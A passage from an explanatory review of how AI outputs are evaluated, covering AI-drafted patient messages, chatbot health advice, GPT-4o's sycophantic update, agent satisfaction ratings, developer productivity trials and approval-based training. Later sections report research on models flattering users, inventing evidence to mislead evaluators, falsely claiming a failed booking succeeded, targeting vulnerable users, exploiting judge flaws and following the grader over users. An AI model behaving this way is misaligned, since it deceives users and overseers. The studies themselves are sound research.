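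The clinicians' own impressions were more favourable. Of 13 survey comments about time, 12 were positive. Average mental load scores fell from 61 to 47 out of 100, and exhaustion scores also fell. Garcia and colleagues suggest that editing may be less tiring than writing even if it takes as long. Only 73 clinicians completed both surveys, and there was no comparison group, so the tool's novelty may explain some of the improvement.

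*AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication*, by Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues (2024), reports a stronger test of the effect on time, run at UC San Diego. The researchers randomly chose which of 52 volunteer physicians would get drafts first, and another 70 physicians worked without drafts. Access to drafts increased reading time by 21.8% and reply length by 17.9%. Writing time fell by 5.9%, which was not statistically significant. For a typical message, that means about six more seconds of reading and perhaps four fewer of writing.

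The largest of these deployments was at NYU Langone Health in New York, where 75 staff handled more than 55,000 messages between October 2023 and August 2024. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (Mandal, Wiesenfeld and colleagues, 2025) reports that staff used 19.4% of drafts. Use rose from 12% to 20% after the hospital improved the model's instructions, so better writing can make up some of the shortfall.

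That 19.4% must be a share of replies. Since 80% of messages got no reply, a share of all messages would mean that staff used the draft for almost every reply they sent. Staff therefore probably used about four of every 100 drafts. NYU Tandon's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* reports a saving of about 20 seconds per message. Even if staff saved that much on all 20 replies, they would lose the whole gain by spending five seconds on each of the 80 drafts for messages that needed no answer.

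Use was much higher at a hospital in Groningen, in the Netherlands, where clinicians started from the draft in 58% of cases, according to *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues, 2025). They wrote faster when they kept a good part of the draft but spent longer reading, so total time hardly changed. The higher rate may reflect different messages or habits. It is also unusual. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, which covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies, describes adoption in real pilots as low. Most of the studies used simulated or anonymised messages, so they could not measure adoption.

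### Why a good draft goes unused

Expert ratings had suggested that clinicians would use drafts more often. At NYU, 16 primary care physicians had rated AI drafts as comparable to colleagues' replies (*Large Language Model–Based Responses to Patients’ In-Basket Messages*). Mass General Brigham's *Pitfalls and Opportunities for Generative AI in Patient Messaging Systems* reports that 58% of GPT-4's replies were judged acceptable without any editing. Hu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses*, found that studies often rated usefulness this way, by whether clinicians thought a draft could go straight to the patient.

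A draft can pass that test and still save no time, because the clinician may already know what she wants to write. One Stanford clinician described a refill request where the draft was almost a whole letter, though the usual reply is one short sentence. An evaluator could reasonably accept that letter, even though a clinician can type the sentence faster than she can read the draft.

A draft may also give advice that suits an average patient but not the one receiving it. A physician in San Diego complained that the drafts always recommended an appointment, while many patients at that clinic had several illnesses and needed help urgently. Such drafts are most useful to someone who doesn't know the patient, and another physician used the drafts mostly when covering for colleagues, whose patients were less familiar.

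Clinicians also differ in what they would write, even with the same information. *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026) compares drafts with replies that clinicians wrote themselves. It again uses F1, which here combines precision (the share of the draft that the clinician could keep) with recall (the share of the clinician's own reply that the draft already contains).

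The best models scored 0.25 to 0.26. Clinicians' replies scored 0.24 when used as drafts for other clinicians. An evaluator would presumably accept many of those replies because experts wrote them, but a colleague would still replace most of the content.

Seegmiller and colleagues interpret 0.26 as a 26% reduction in editing. This probably overstates the saving, because a clinician who writes a reply from scratch has nothing to delete. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, with instructions on what to include, had a precision of 0.20 and a recall of 0.43. If the clinician would have written ten sentences, the draft supplies 4.3 of them. But at that precision the draft has about 21.5 sentences, so she must delete the other 17.2. She saves time only if reading and deleting a sentence takes less than a quarter as long as writing one (4.3 / 17.2 = 0.25). Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When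 Writing to Patients* (2026) warns that editing may take longer than writing the reply.

The right reply is often a question. Clinicians asked about symptoms in 36% of their replies, but three small models without special instructions did so in only 2% of their drafts. 89% of the drafts gave a medical assessment, compared with 34% of clinicians' replies. An evaluator who reads a confident, complete answer may not notice that the draft should have asked a question first. Much of this fault is easy to correct, since a prompt listing the kinds of content clinicians use raised the share of drafts with symptom questions to 26%.

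These scores only estimate editing, because no clinician in the study edited the drafts. A program compared each draft with a reply that a clinician had written without seeing it. Clinicians may send a sound draft even if they would have written it differently, so the scores probably understate how much of the drafts they would keep.

### What editing reveals about quality

Observed editing records what the person responsible for the reply did, so it seems to avoid the weaknesses of expert ratings, but the result depends on what researchers count. Stanford counted clicks on "start with draft", and a clinician can click and then rewrite everything. In Groningen, some clinicians started from the draft and removed more than 90% of it. Those who kept more than 10% kept 86% on average, but that average excludes the drafts that clinicians rejected.

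The amount of text changed is also a poor guide to how much the changes matter. Tai-Seale and colleagues reproduce a draft about a patient's medication and the reply the physician sent. The physician kept the greetings and most of the wording. But where the draft offered to prescribe a dose of 1.75 mg, the physician wrote that this dose was fairly high and asked what the patient thought about side effects. A measure of overlapping words would count this as light editing, although the physician had removed the offer to prescribe.

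Light editing can also mean that nobody read the draft carefully. Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages with AI drafts, four of which contained serious errors. According to epocrates, a medical reference service, 13 to 15 of the physicians failed to deal properly with each error. Seven to nine physicians (35% to 45%) sent each flawed draft unedited, so another four to eight edited it but left the error in. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* reports that all but one physician sent at least one reply containing an error.

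Those unedited drafts would count as successes by the usual measures. The physicians cared about errors, and 75% of them considered the drafts safe to use, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. In San Diego, one physician who strongly recommended the tool still worried about inaccuracies "that I may miss due to busy workload".

Evaluators with time to look for errors are better judges of safety than clinicians clearing an inbox. At Mass General Brigham, evaluators judged 7% of GPT-4's replies unsafe if left unedited. Physicians in the study by Biro and colleagues missed about two thirds of the flawed drafts. If both figures applied to the same hospital and clinicians used every draft, nearly five in every 100 replies sent to patients would be unsafe. A hospital that tracked only edits would not notice any of them. This estimate is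 only illustrative, because the two studies used different messages and definitions of an error.

Expert ratings were also partly right about tone. Some physicians in San Diego valued the drafts' empathy, as Ayers and colleagues' evaluators had, but others found the drafts too nice and wordy. At Stanford, tone drew 14 negative comments, more than any other topic, and 10 positive ones. Neither study asked patients, who could help settle the matter.

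The latest comparison, *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (2026), again relies on ratings. Clinicians rated replies to 51 messages from cancer patients. They preferred the replies from two hospital-run models to Epic's drafts and expected the models' replies to need less editing. The study recommends testing whether this reduces work. To measure quality and haste separately, a hospital could record the edits and have a second clinician, with no other messages waiting, check a sample of the sent replies.

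### Models alone, people with models, and people without

A clinician can recognise a poor draft if she reads it carefully, but a person with a sudden headache usually can't tell when a chatbot's answer is poor. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested whether chatbots help such people decide what to do.

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student who develops a severe headache at the cinema, and agreed on the right course of action for each. The five options ranged from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the medical conditions that could explain the symptoms. The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK, who each read one or two scenarios, chose a course of action and named the conditions they had considered. Three groups each used one model, either OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama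 3 or Cohere's Command R+. A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet search or their own knowledge. Each of the four groups gave 600 responses.

The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models. The table compares how the models did alone with what they told participants.

| Model | Right course of action, alone | Relevant condition named, alone | Relevant condition named in conversation |
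|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 64.7% | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 48.8% | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 55.5% | 90.8% | 73.2% |

Participants using chatbots did much worse than the models themselves. In each of the three chatbot groups, no more than 34.5% of responses named a relevant condition, and no more than 44.2% gave the right course of action. The control group was about as good at choosing what to do and clearly better at naming relevant conditions, with odds 1.76 times the chatbot users', which implies a rate of up to about 48%.

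The gap between model and user depends on the question. Working alone, the models named the condition correctly in an average of 94.9% of cases, at least 60 points above the people using them. They chose the right course of action in an average of only 56.3%, about 12 points above users. The course of action matters more to someone deciding whether to call an ambulance, and an evaluator who tested only whether the models could name the illness would have been far too optimistic about that advice, even before any user was involved.

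### Where the information was lost

The loss happened in two stages. Alone, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, but in conversation with participants they did so in about 69%. The final answers included a relevant condition in at most 34.5% of cases, so more than half of the total drop came after the model had mentioned one.

The first loss came partly from what participants typed. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations and found that 16 began with only part of the necessary information. In seven of these, the participant mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked, but in the other nine the participant never did. The Reddit questions in the study by Ayers and colleagues averaged 180 words, so they were probably a poor guide to how a model handles a short or incomplete message.

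The models made mistakes of their own. In two cases, a model focused on one unimportant term in the message, such as "Saudi Arabia". In another, it recommended both an incomplete American phone number and the Australian emergency line. Two participants described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, but one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

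The second loss came when participants chose among the model's suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were relevant. Participants listed an average of 1.33, of which 38.7% were relevant, so they did only slightly better than if they had picked at random. A doctor reading the transcript may judge the answer acceptable because it includes the right condition, but the participant has little basis for choosing between two or three plausible illnesses.

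The way researchers scored the answers may explain part of the gap. A response counted as correct if it included at least one relevant condition, which favors longer lists, and participants' lists were short. But the control group answered the same question and did better, so scoring alone can't explain why chatbots failed to help.

Scores on medical exam questions did not predict these problems. In several cases a model scored above 80% on questions about the same medical conditions, while fewer than 20% of its users gave a correct answer. Simulated users did better than the real participants, and their results only weakly predicted which scenarios people would find hard.

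### What newer models might change

The experiment ran from August to October 2024, and today's models are far stronger than the three it tested. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but are unsure whether users would benefit.

Their data give some reason for doubt. GPT-4o chose the right course of action 16 percentage points more often than Llama 3 when tested alone, yet the participants using either model did about as well as the control group. More medical knowledge could also do very little to help the models name conditions, since they already scored 94.9% on that task alone. Users would probably gain more from a model that asks about missing symptoms before it answers and then gives one clear recommendation. Current models may already do this better, but showing that it helps would require a new trial with people.

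Such a trial would still have limits. The participants were acting out an illness for £2.25, without the fear or pain that might make a real patient more careful or less able to think clearly. They also couldn't check their own bodies for a symptom the scenario left out. Bean and colleagues recommend moving to more realistic tests once models succeed in invented scenarios.

A new trial would also need doctors to set the standard, as this one did. Participants in every group tended to underestimate how urgent the situation was, and they could not have reported that mistake themselves. The doctors' answers showed that people using chatbots were choosing wrongly, while the models' scores when tested alone correctly showed that the models had the medical knowledge.

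## When satisfaction is a poor guide to quality

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, largely because the users who had tried it liked it. The company began withdrawing it within days. The update had made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning more likely to flatter users or agree with them even when they were wrong or when agreeing could harm them. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, cites a Bloomberg report that ChatGPT wrote affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness for someone who pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for them.

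### Why OpenAI released the update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company trains and tests such updates. During training, the model writes replies, several reward signals score them, and high-scoring replies become more likely. The April update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. This and other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. The company called this an early assessment and did not estimate how much each change contributed.

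Before the release, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users and looked at their clicks, their choices between pairs of replies and how they used ChatGPT. These results and those of its standard evaluations were favourable. But some expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, reported that its behaviour felt "slightly off". They did not name sycophancy as the problem and were more worried about the model's tone and style. No test before release measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's published guidelines for its models already discouraged it.

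OpenAI weighed the testers' unease against the users' approval and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision. The update reached everyone on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the company could see a problem and changed the model's system prompt, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version.

The trial with users was a weak check on this fault because it relied partly on the same kind of clicks that had helped train the model. If people tend to click thumbs-up on flattery, a model trained on their clicks will do well in a trial that counts those clicks.

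Users also recognised the problem, since many complained after the update was released. They probably noticed it over several conversations, whereas a click records a reaction to one reply. A user may enjoy being called brilliant once but find it irritating by the tenth time. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

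One case is also weak evidence of how reliable the testers are. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, but it does not say in its account how often testers had disliked an update that turned out well. If testers have doubts about most updates, their doubts about this one were only a weak warning.

Afterwards, OpenAI promised to consider blocking a release over problems with a model's behaviour, even if the only evidence is testers' impressions and trials with users look good. It also planned to test for sycophancy, give hands-on testing more weight and let volunteers try some updates early. Volunteers could be especially useful because they can explain what they dislike. OpenAI did not say how much unease among testers would stop a release.

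### Satisfied customers and failed tasks

*GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026) examined whether satisfaction ratings show if a customer-service agent has completed its task. Language models played both the agents and the customers, who wanted help with shop orders or flights. A mostly automatic check of the shop's or airline's records then determined whether the agent had done what the task required.

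Three annotators from outside the project read 150 transcripts without knowing the outcomes and rated each for satisfaction on a scale of 1 to 7. They agreed well, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.79. Two LLM judges' ratings correlated with theirs at 0.85 and 0.83, about as closely as the annotators' ratings did with one another. Based on agreement alone, a team would have good reason to replace the annotators with either judge.

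Yet the annotators' ratings had almost no relation to success. If a rating of 5 or higher counts as satisfied, the published figures imply these totals:

| | Task completed | Task failed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated satisfactory | 17 | 23 | 40 |
| Rated lower | 47 | 63 | 110 |
| Total | 64 | 86 | 150 |

The agent failed in 57.5% of the 40 satisfactory conversations and 57.3% of the other 110. Cohen's kappa between satisfaction and success is 0.00. Because the satisfactory group is small, its true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from 42% to 72%. But the correlation between rating and success across all 150 conversations was −0.15, with a 95% interval of roughly −0.30 to 0.01, so a useful positive relationship is unlikely.

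The annotators' helpfulness ratings were no better a guide than their satisfaction ratings, as 63.3% of the conversations they rated highly for helpfulness had failed.

No real customers took part, so the study tests satisfaction as a criterion for success, not how well real users judge the service they receive. A real customer would know what she had asked for and would notice if the wrong shoes arrived, so her rating a week later might reflect success much more accurately.

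The sample may also exaggerate the problem because it includes versions of an agent that the researchers deliberately handicapped. One version had to stop after six steps and never completed a task, but it seemed helpful until it stopped. The annotators gave it 4.64 on average, more than the 4.15 they gave the standard version, which completed 67% of its tasks. Few companies would keep an agent in service for long if it never completed a task.

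### What a check against company policy added

Bodhwani and colleagues also used two LLM judges. Across about 3,700 conversations with 25 agents, 40.2% of tasks failed. The first judge could see the customer's goal and the agent's actions, such as changes to a booking, and its instructions put company policy and task completion first. Of the conversations it accepted, 20.0% had failed. The second judge saw only what the customer would see and rated satisfaction, and 32.7% of the conversations it accepted had failed.

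Given one successful and one failed conversation, the policy-aware judge would score the successful one higher about 73% of the time. The satisfaction judge would do so 49% of the time, no better than guessing. Bodhwani and colleagues attribute the difference to the evidence each judge could see. The judges also had different instructions, so a useful test would be to give the satisfaction judge the same evidence and measure how much it improves.

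The policy-aware judge still made many mistakes. It accepted 1,460 conversations, including 292 failures, and the published totals imply that it rejected around 1,030 of about 2,200 successes. It helped much less on what appears to be the annotators' own sample, where 47.6% of the conversations it accepted had failed, compared with 57.3% of the whole sample.

Satisfaction was more useful for comparing agents than for judging single conversations. When two agents' success rates differed by at least 10 percentage points, the satisfaction judge ranked them correctly about 90% of the time. When the difference was smaller, the satisfaction judge ranked the worse agent higher in 30% of pairs, and the policy-aware judge did so in 31%. A company deciding whether to release an update often compares two versions of similar quality, so neither judge would be a safe basis for that decision.

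### Developers who thought AI had made them faster

People can also misjudge how much AI helps with work they know well. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial in which METR tested this. The 16 developers had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years, and they completed 246 real tasks of about two hours each.

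A simulated coin toss decided whether the developer could use AI for each task. Most used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, leading models at the time. They could also choose not to use AI on a task where the trial allowed it. The researchers measured:

change in time = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1

After adjustment for task difficulty, developers took 19% longer with AI, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39%. They had predicted that AI would reduce their time by 24%, and after the trial they still estimated that it had reduced it by 20%.

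The developers could generally judge time reasonably well. Their forecasts for individual tasks correlated with the actual times at about 0.6, and the trial's result relies on times they recorded themselves. They knew how long each task had taken, but they did each task only once, so they didn't know how long it would have taken under the other condition.

The randomised comparison showed that outside experts' general impressions were an even worse guide than the developers' own. Becker and colleagues gave 34 economics experts and 54 machine-learning experts detailed information about the trial, and the two groups predicted that AI would cut the time by 39% and 38% respectively.

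The recordings and interviews suggest where the time went. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions, and 56% of them often had to make major changes to AI code. They spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up the AI's output and 4% waiting for it. The AI also lacked their unwritten knowledge of the projects, which were large and had high standards. On a small new project, the same tools might have saved time.

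The developers may have felt faster because the work was easier. One said that using AI felt like less effort, though another noticed no difference. After the trial, 69% kept using Cursor, and Becker and colleagues doubt that they did so only because they were wrong about their speed.

### What has changed since the trial

METR began a larger trial in August 2025 with newer tools. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports results from 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers from the first trial took 18% less time when they could use AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new developers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include no change, so either result could be due to chance.

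METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part left out some tasks for the same reason. For example, if a developer has ten tasks of equal length, and AI would cut the time by 10% on six of them and by 60% on the other four, it would save her 30% overall. If she leaves out two of those four, the trial will show a saving of only 22.5%. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged more developers. Those who ran several AI agents at once found it hard to record their time.

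Developers' estimates of their own gains are now much larger. In METR's (2026) survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Respondents gave lower estimates of how much more valuable their work had become, with medians between 1.4 and 2 times. One reason for the gap is that people use AI for jobs that were not worth doing before, such as building a dashboard their project hardly needs. METR also looked at public work by two people who had claimed at least a tenfold increase in value, and it is confident that both overstated the increase.

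METR recommends that future surveys ask managers or productivity researchers instead. They may have a better view of a team's total output, but given the outside experts' forecasts in 2025, it would be sensible to test their accuracy first. The accuracy of an LLM judge also needs testing. In an exploratory analysis, METR (2026) had an LLM estimate how long seven of its staff would have needed without AI for work they had done with Claude Code. The estimated time savings ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times, but nobody had done the same work without AI to check the estimates.

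A newer pilot doesn't rely on anyone's impression. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned people to do the same task with either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the other group achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The pilot compares only the two models, so it can't show how much faster people work with either one than without AI.

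AI very probably makes most developers faster now, but nobody has a reliable figure for how much. Faster developers don't necessarily make the firm more productive to the same degree. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) studied 718 firms and found that AI increased coding productivity, but the gains did not fully carry over into software output. With AI agents, reviews took longer and more changes needed revision. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* likewise reports that developers who use AI write much more code but do not release as much new software.

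### Liking, endorsement and benefit

A team that wants to satisfy users could be aiming for output that they like, output that they would endorse on reflection, or output that benefits them. Users like an output if they react well to it at the time, for example with a thumbs-up. They would endorse it on reflection if they would choose it by their own standards after learning the relevant facts and thinking them over. It benefits them if it leaves them better off, even if they never find out.

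The cases above differ on all three:

| Case | Liked at the time | Endorsed on reflection | Beneficial |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's flattery | Yes, by users in the trial | Not by those who complained | Harmful in some cases |
| A pleasant agent that fails to change an order | Yes, by some annotators | Presumably not | No |
| AI coding tools in early 2025 | Yes, by most of the developers | Unknown | Not for speed, perhaps for effort |

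Continued use of Cursor could reflect any of the three. Some developers may have kept using it because they believed it saved time, and would have stopped if they had known it didn't. Others may have been happy to work more slowly if the work was less tiring. METR could separate these groups by telling developers their results and recording who still wanted the tool.

People can also endorse something that is not to their financial benefit. Suppose the financial adviser's client wants a fixed interest rate, and the adviser explains that it will probably cost more than a variable rate. The client understands this but still wants the fixed rate, because she worries about rising payments and values certainty more than the expected saving.

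### What experts can judge better

Experts are most useful for judging benefit when the benefit depends on a fact the user can't easily check, such as how urgent a symptom is or whether a figure in a memo is right. But they need the relevant evidence. The outside experts in METR's 2025 trial knew a lot about AI or economics but had no measurements of the developers' speed, whereas the maintainers in METR's merge study could inspect the code itself.

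Users are better judges of what they like than outsiders, who often misread users' reactions even when they can read the whole conversation. Judging whether a user would endorse an output requires knowing both her preferences and the relevant facts. An expert can supply facts she lacks and can safely assume that she doesn't want a wrong figure in her memo, but can't work out from those facts how much she values certainty over cost, or ease over speed.

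Some of OpenAI's testers may have sensed that users would not endorse the flattery once they noticed it. OpenAI could have tested this by showing users several of their own conversations together, pointing out where the model had agreed with something false, and asking whether they wanted more replies like those. That would have taken longer than counting clicks but been a much better test of what users wanted.

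### Where expert judgement overrides preferences

Deferring to experts becomes a problem when they treat a difference in priorities as a mistake. For example, an evaluator who marks down a memo for recommending the fixed rate a client wants is ignoring the client's reasons for wanting it. An evaluator who faults a developer for knowingly choosing a slower but less tiring way to work is likewise ignoring her reasons, although her employer may have a legitimate interest in her speed.

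Tone is harder to judge because flattery and encouragement can look alike. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* acknowledges that a single default personality can't suit all 500 million people who were using ChatGPT each week. Someone who wants encouragement before a job interview is not asking for anything false. Making every reply cool and critical to prevent sycophancy would needlessly override that preference. Testers should therefore check whether a reply supports a false belief or a harmful plan, and let users decide how warm it should be.

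Expert criteria can also serve someone other than the user. If an airline's policy forbids a refund, a judge that applies the policy should approve an agent that refuses one, even though the customer would be better off with the money. The airline may be entitled to refuse, but the agent's success rate then doesn't measure how much customers benefit.

When experts and users disagree, a team can tell the user what the expert found and ask her again. If the adviser sees the wrong figure and wants it corrected, the expert's verdict reflected her wishes better than her first reaction did. If the client hears what the fixed rate will cost and still wants it, the evaluator should accept her choice. The question needs careful wording, because an expert can easily pressure someone into agreeing. Asking again about every output would be too slow, but a team could do so for a random sample of disagreements.

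Even a user's considered choice doesn't settle whether an output is acceptable when its flaws cause problems for other people. A developer may be content to submit AI code that works but is hard to maintain. The project's maintainers will have to deal with that code later, so their objections should count even if the developer has heard them and disagrees.

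## Models trained to win an evaluator's approval

Developers also use acceptance judgements to train models. Training makes high-scoring outputs more likely, as it did with GPT-4o. Researchers call this method reinforcement learning and the score the reward. If the reward is an evaluator's approval, training favours whatever the evaluator accepts, including errors the evaluator misses.

### How selecting for approval selects mistakes

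In this example, a model drafts 100 memos, 50 correct and 50 with a serious error. The evaluator accepts all the correct memos and 10 of the wrong ones. The second column of the table shows the result if the trained model writes only the kinds of memo she accepts, in the same proportions. The third shows the result if convincing errors are easier for the model to learn than correct work.

| | Before training | After training on approval | If convincing errors are easier to learn |
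|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and accepted | 50 | 83 | 45 |
| Wrong but accepted | 10 | 17 | 45 |
| Wrong and rejected | 40 | 0 | 10 |
| Acceptance rate | 60% | 100% | 90% |
| Share of wrong memos that she catches | 80% | 0% | 18% |

In the second column, training has raised the number of correct memos from 50 to 83. But the evaluator used to catch 80% of the wrong memos and now catches none, although her skill and standards haven't changed, so her verdict on a single memo no longer helps to tell whether it is correct.

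In the third column, the acceptance rate rises by 30 points while correctness falls by five. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, work out when this happens. If p is the acceptance rate and q is the share of accepted outputs that are wrong, then:

share of correct outputs = p × (1 − q)

This is 0.60 × (1 − 1/6) = 50% before training and 0.90 × (1 − 0.5) = 45% in the third column. Correctness falls whenever q rises enough to outweigh the rise in p.

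Moya and colleagues also prove that a developer can't detect the problem from training records alone. An accepted error earns the same reward as a correct answer, so the records would look the same whichever accepted outputs were wrong. For this proof, they assume that the evaluator's standards stay fixed, that the evaluator accepts every correct answer, and that the developer has no other information about which answers are correct.

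A flaw in the evaluator matters only if the model comes across it. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) describes an LLM judge built to accept any answer that lacked the usual box around it. During training, the model began to exploit this flaw after the judge had accepted about 300 such answers. But a model that the researchers had not primed to write unboxed answers produced only five in 76,800 attempts and did not learn to exploit the flaw.

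### Evaluators with three or ten minutes

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested how such training affects human evaluators. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers usually train a second program, called a reward model, to imitate people's judgements, because people are too slow to score every output.

In a reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. One reward model had learned from human judgements of similar arguments, and the other from Chatbot Arena, a website where people ask questions and compare two models' answers. In a programming task, the model earned the reward if its program passed the two easiest tests. The researchers chose this rule because evaluators in a pilot had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

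For the main results, 35 people hired through Upwork had three minutes to judge each answer, with access to the passage. Ten students had ten minutes to judge each program and could write and run tests. None of the evaluators knew whether an output came from before or after training, and they earned more for correct verdicts. To determine which outputs were correct, the researchers compared the answers with those of people who had no time limit and ran an average of 34 tests on each program.

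| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward from similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, reward from Chatbot Arena | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely rose in any of the three experiments. In the first, the evaluators ended up wrong more than half the time. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so it shows that wrong answers became more convincing.

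The students spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds compared with 540), so carelessness doesn't explain the result. The trained model's wrong programs could pass every one of a student's three to five tests, whereas the earlier model's usually failed the first. The trained model's were also harder to read, so students depended more on those tests. In the reading task, the trained model invented quotations and statistics that evaluators found persuasive.

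### A reading task that the model could not do

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found serious faults in the training for the reading task. The code cut the passages so short that, by GPT-4o's estimate, 86% to 88% of the questions were impossible to answer. The reward model never received the passage, so it could reward only what sounded right. The trained model therefore had little chance to learn the right answers.

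When Chandna and colleagues gave both the full passages and switched to a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. With the newer model but shortened passages, accuracy stayed near chance. They repeated only the experiment with the Chatbot Arena reward and did not rerun the human evaluation. They also accept that training on human feedback can reward models for misleading people.

The original team's reply appears in *do language models really learn to mislead humans via rlhf*, another version of the critique. They argue that they withheld the passage from the reward model on purpose, because real evaluators lack the time to check long sources. This defends a narrower conclusion than their paper's title suggests, namely that training for the approval of a judge who can't see the source teaches a model to be persuasive. It provides little evidence about training where the judge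 can see the source.

The programming result holds up better. The code also cut about a third of the programming problems short, and a tight length limit may have encouraged dense programs, but the critics would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect. Both original models were small and are now very old, so the exact percentages are only of historical interest.

### When the approval comes from users

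Users know what they wanted, but they can approve an output that contains a mistake they can't see. Rewarding a model for their approval selects for such mistakes too, as OpenAI found when it added user feedback to the reward for its GPT-4o update.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small model on the approval of simulated users. In one task, a booking tool failed with an error that the user could not see. Users tended to react badly when the model mentioned the error, so the model learned to claim that the booking had gone through.

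In another test, only 2% of the simulated users rewarded the assistant for encouraging harmful behaviour, such as drug use. The model learned to recognise these users and encourage them, while treating the other 98% normally. A team that read 50 random conversations would have a 36% chance of seeing none with these vulnerable users. Using LLM judges to filter the training data helped in some cases, but in others the model learned subtler manipulation. The experiment shows that a model can learn to single out such users, but not how many real users would reward such encouragement.

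In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried the approach on real users of Meta's chatbot. They built a program to predict whether a reply would receive a "Love" reaction. Across ten versions of the chatbot that Meta had not trained on these predictions, the program's scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual rate of Love reactions. They then made the predictions part of the training reward, alongside separate scores for helpfulness and safety.

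The version with the most weight on Love reactions received 28% more of them, but its helpfulness score fell by 16%. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%. Users often leave a Love reaction at the end of a conversation, and the model had started to end conversations for no reason. Only about one reply in 1,000 gets a Love reaction, so the gain was about 28 reactions per 100,000 replies. Over the same number of replies, about 2,080 more contained "bye".

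The program correctly predicted that reactions would increase, but a reaction was a less reliable sign of a useful reply. The helpfulness score was based on expert annotators' preferences, so in this case evaluators helped to reveal a fault that user approval had rewarded. A version with less weight on Love reactions gained 9.7% in reactions and lost only 4% in helpfulness, which suggests that developers can limit the damage by giving approval less weight in the reward.

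### Models that follow the grader

Beyond a few tricks, a model might learn a more general strategy of working out what its grader rewards and doing that. The grader is whatever scores the model's outputs, often a program. If the grader rewards what users want, a model that follows the grader behaves exactly like one that follows the users, so ordinary tests can't distinguish them.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, created cases where the two wanted different things. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, generated thousands of fictional news articles, memos and manuals about how code should look. One choice was whether to put text in single or double quotation marks, which makes no difference to how a program runs. They trained one copy of a model on documents in which the grader rewarded single marks and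 users preferred double, and another copy on the reverse. They then calculated:

grader gap = share using single marks when the grader prefers single − share using single marks when the grader prefers double

A positive gap means the model follows the grader more than the users, and a negative gap means the opposite. The documents had to cover both the grader's and the users' preferences, because a model that learned only the grader's might generalize them to users.

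The team applied this method to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at successive stages of one training run. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, reports results from 36 retrained copies of each version. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the grader gap grew during training, whether the documents set the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented EU law. The gap changed much less when the documents left out the grader and set two of the others against each other. Two of the four main tests showed a clear rise, and two gave mixed results.

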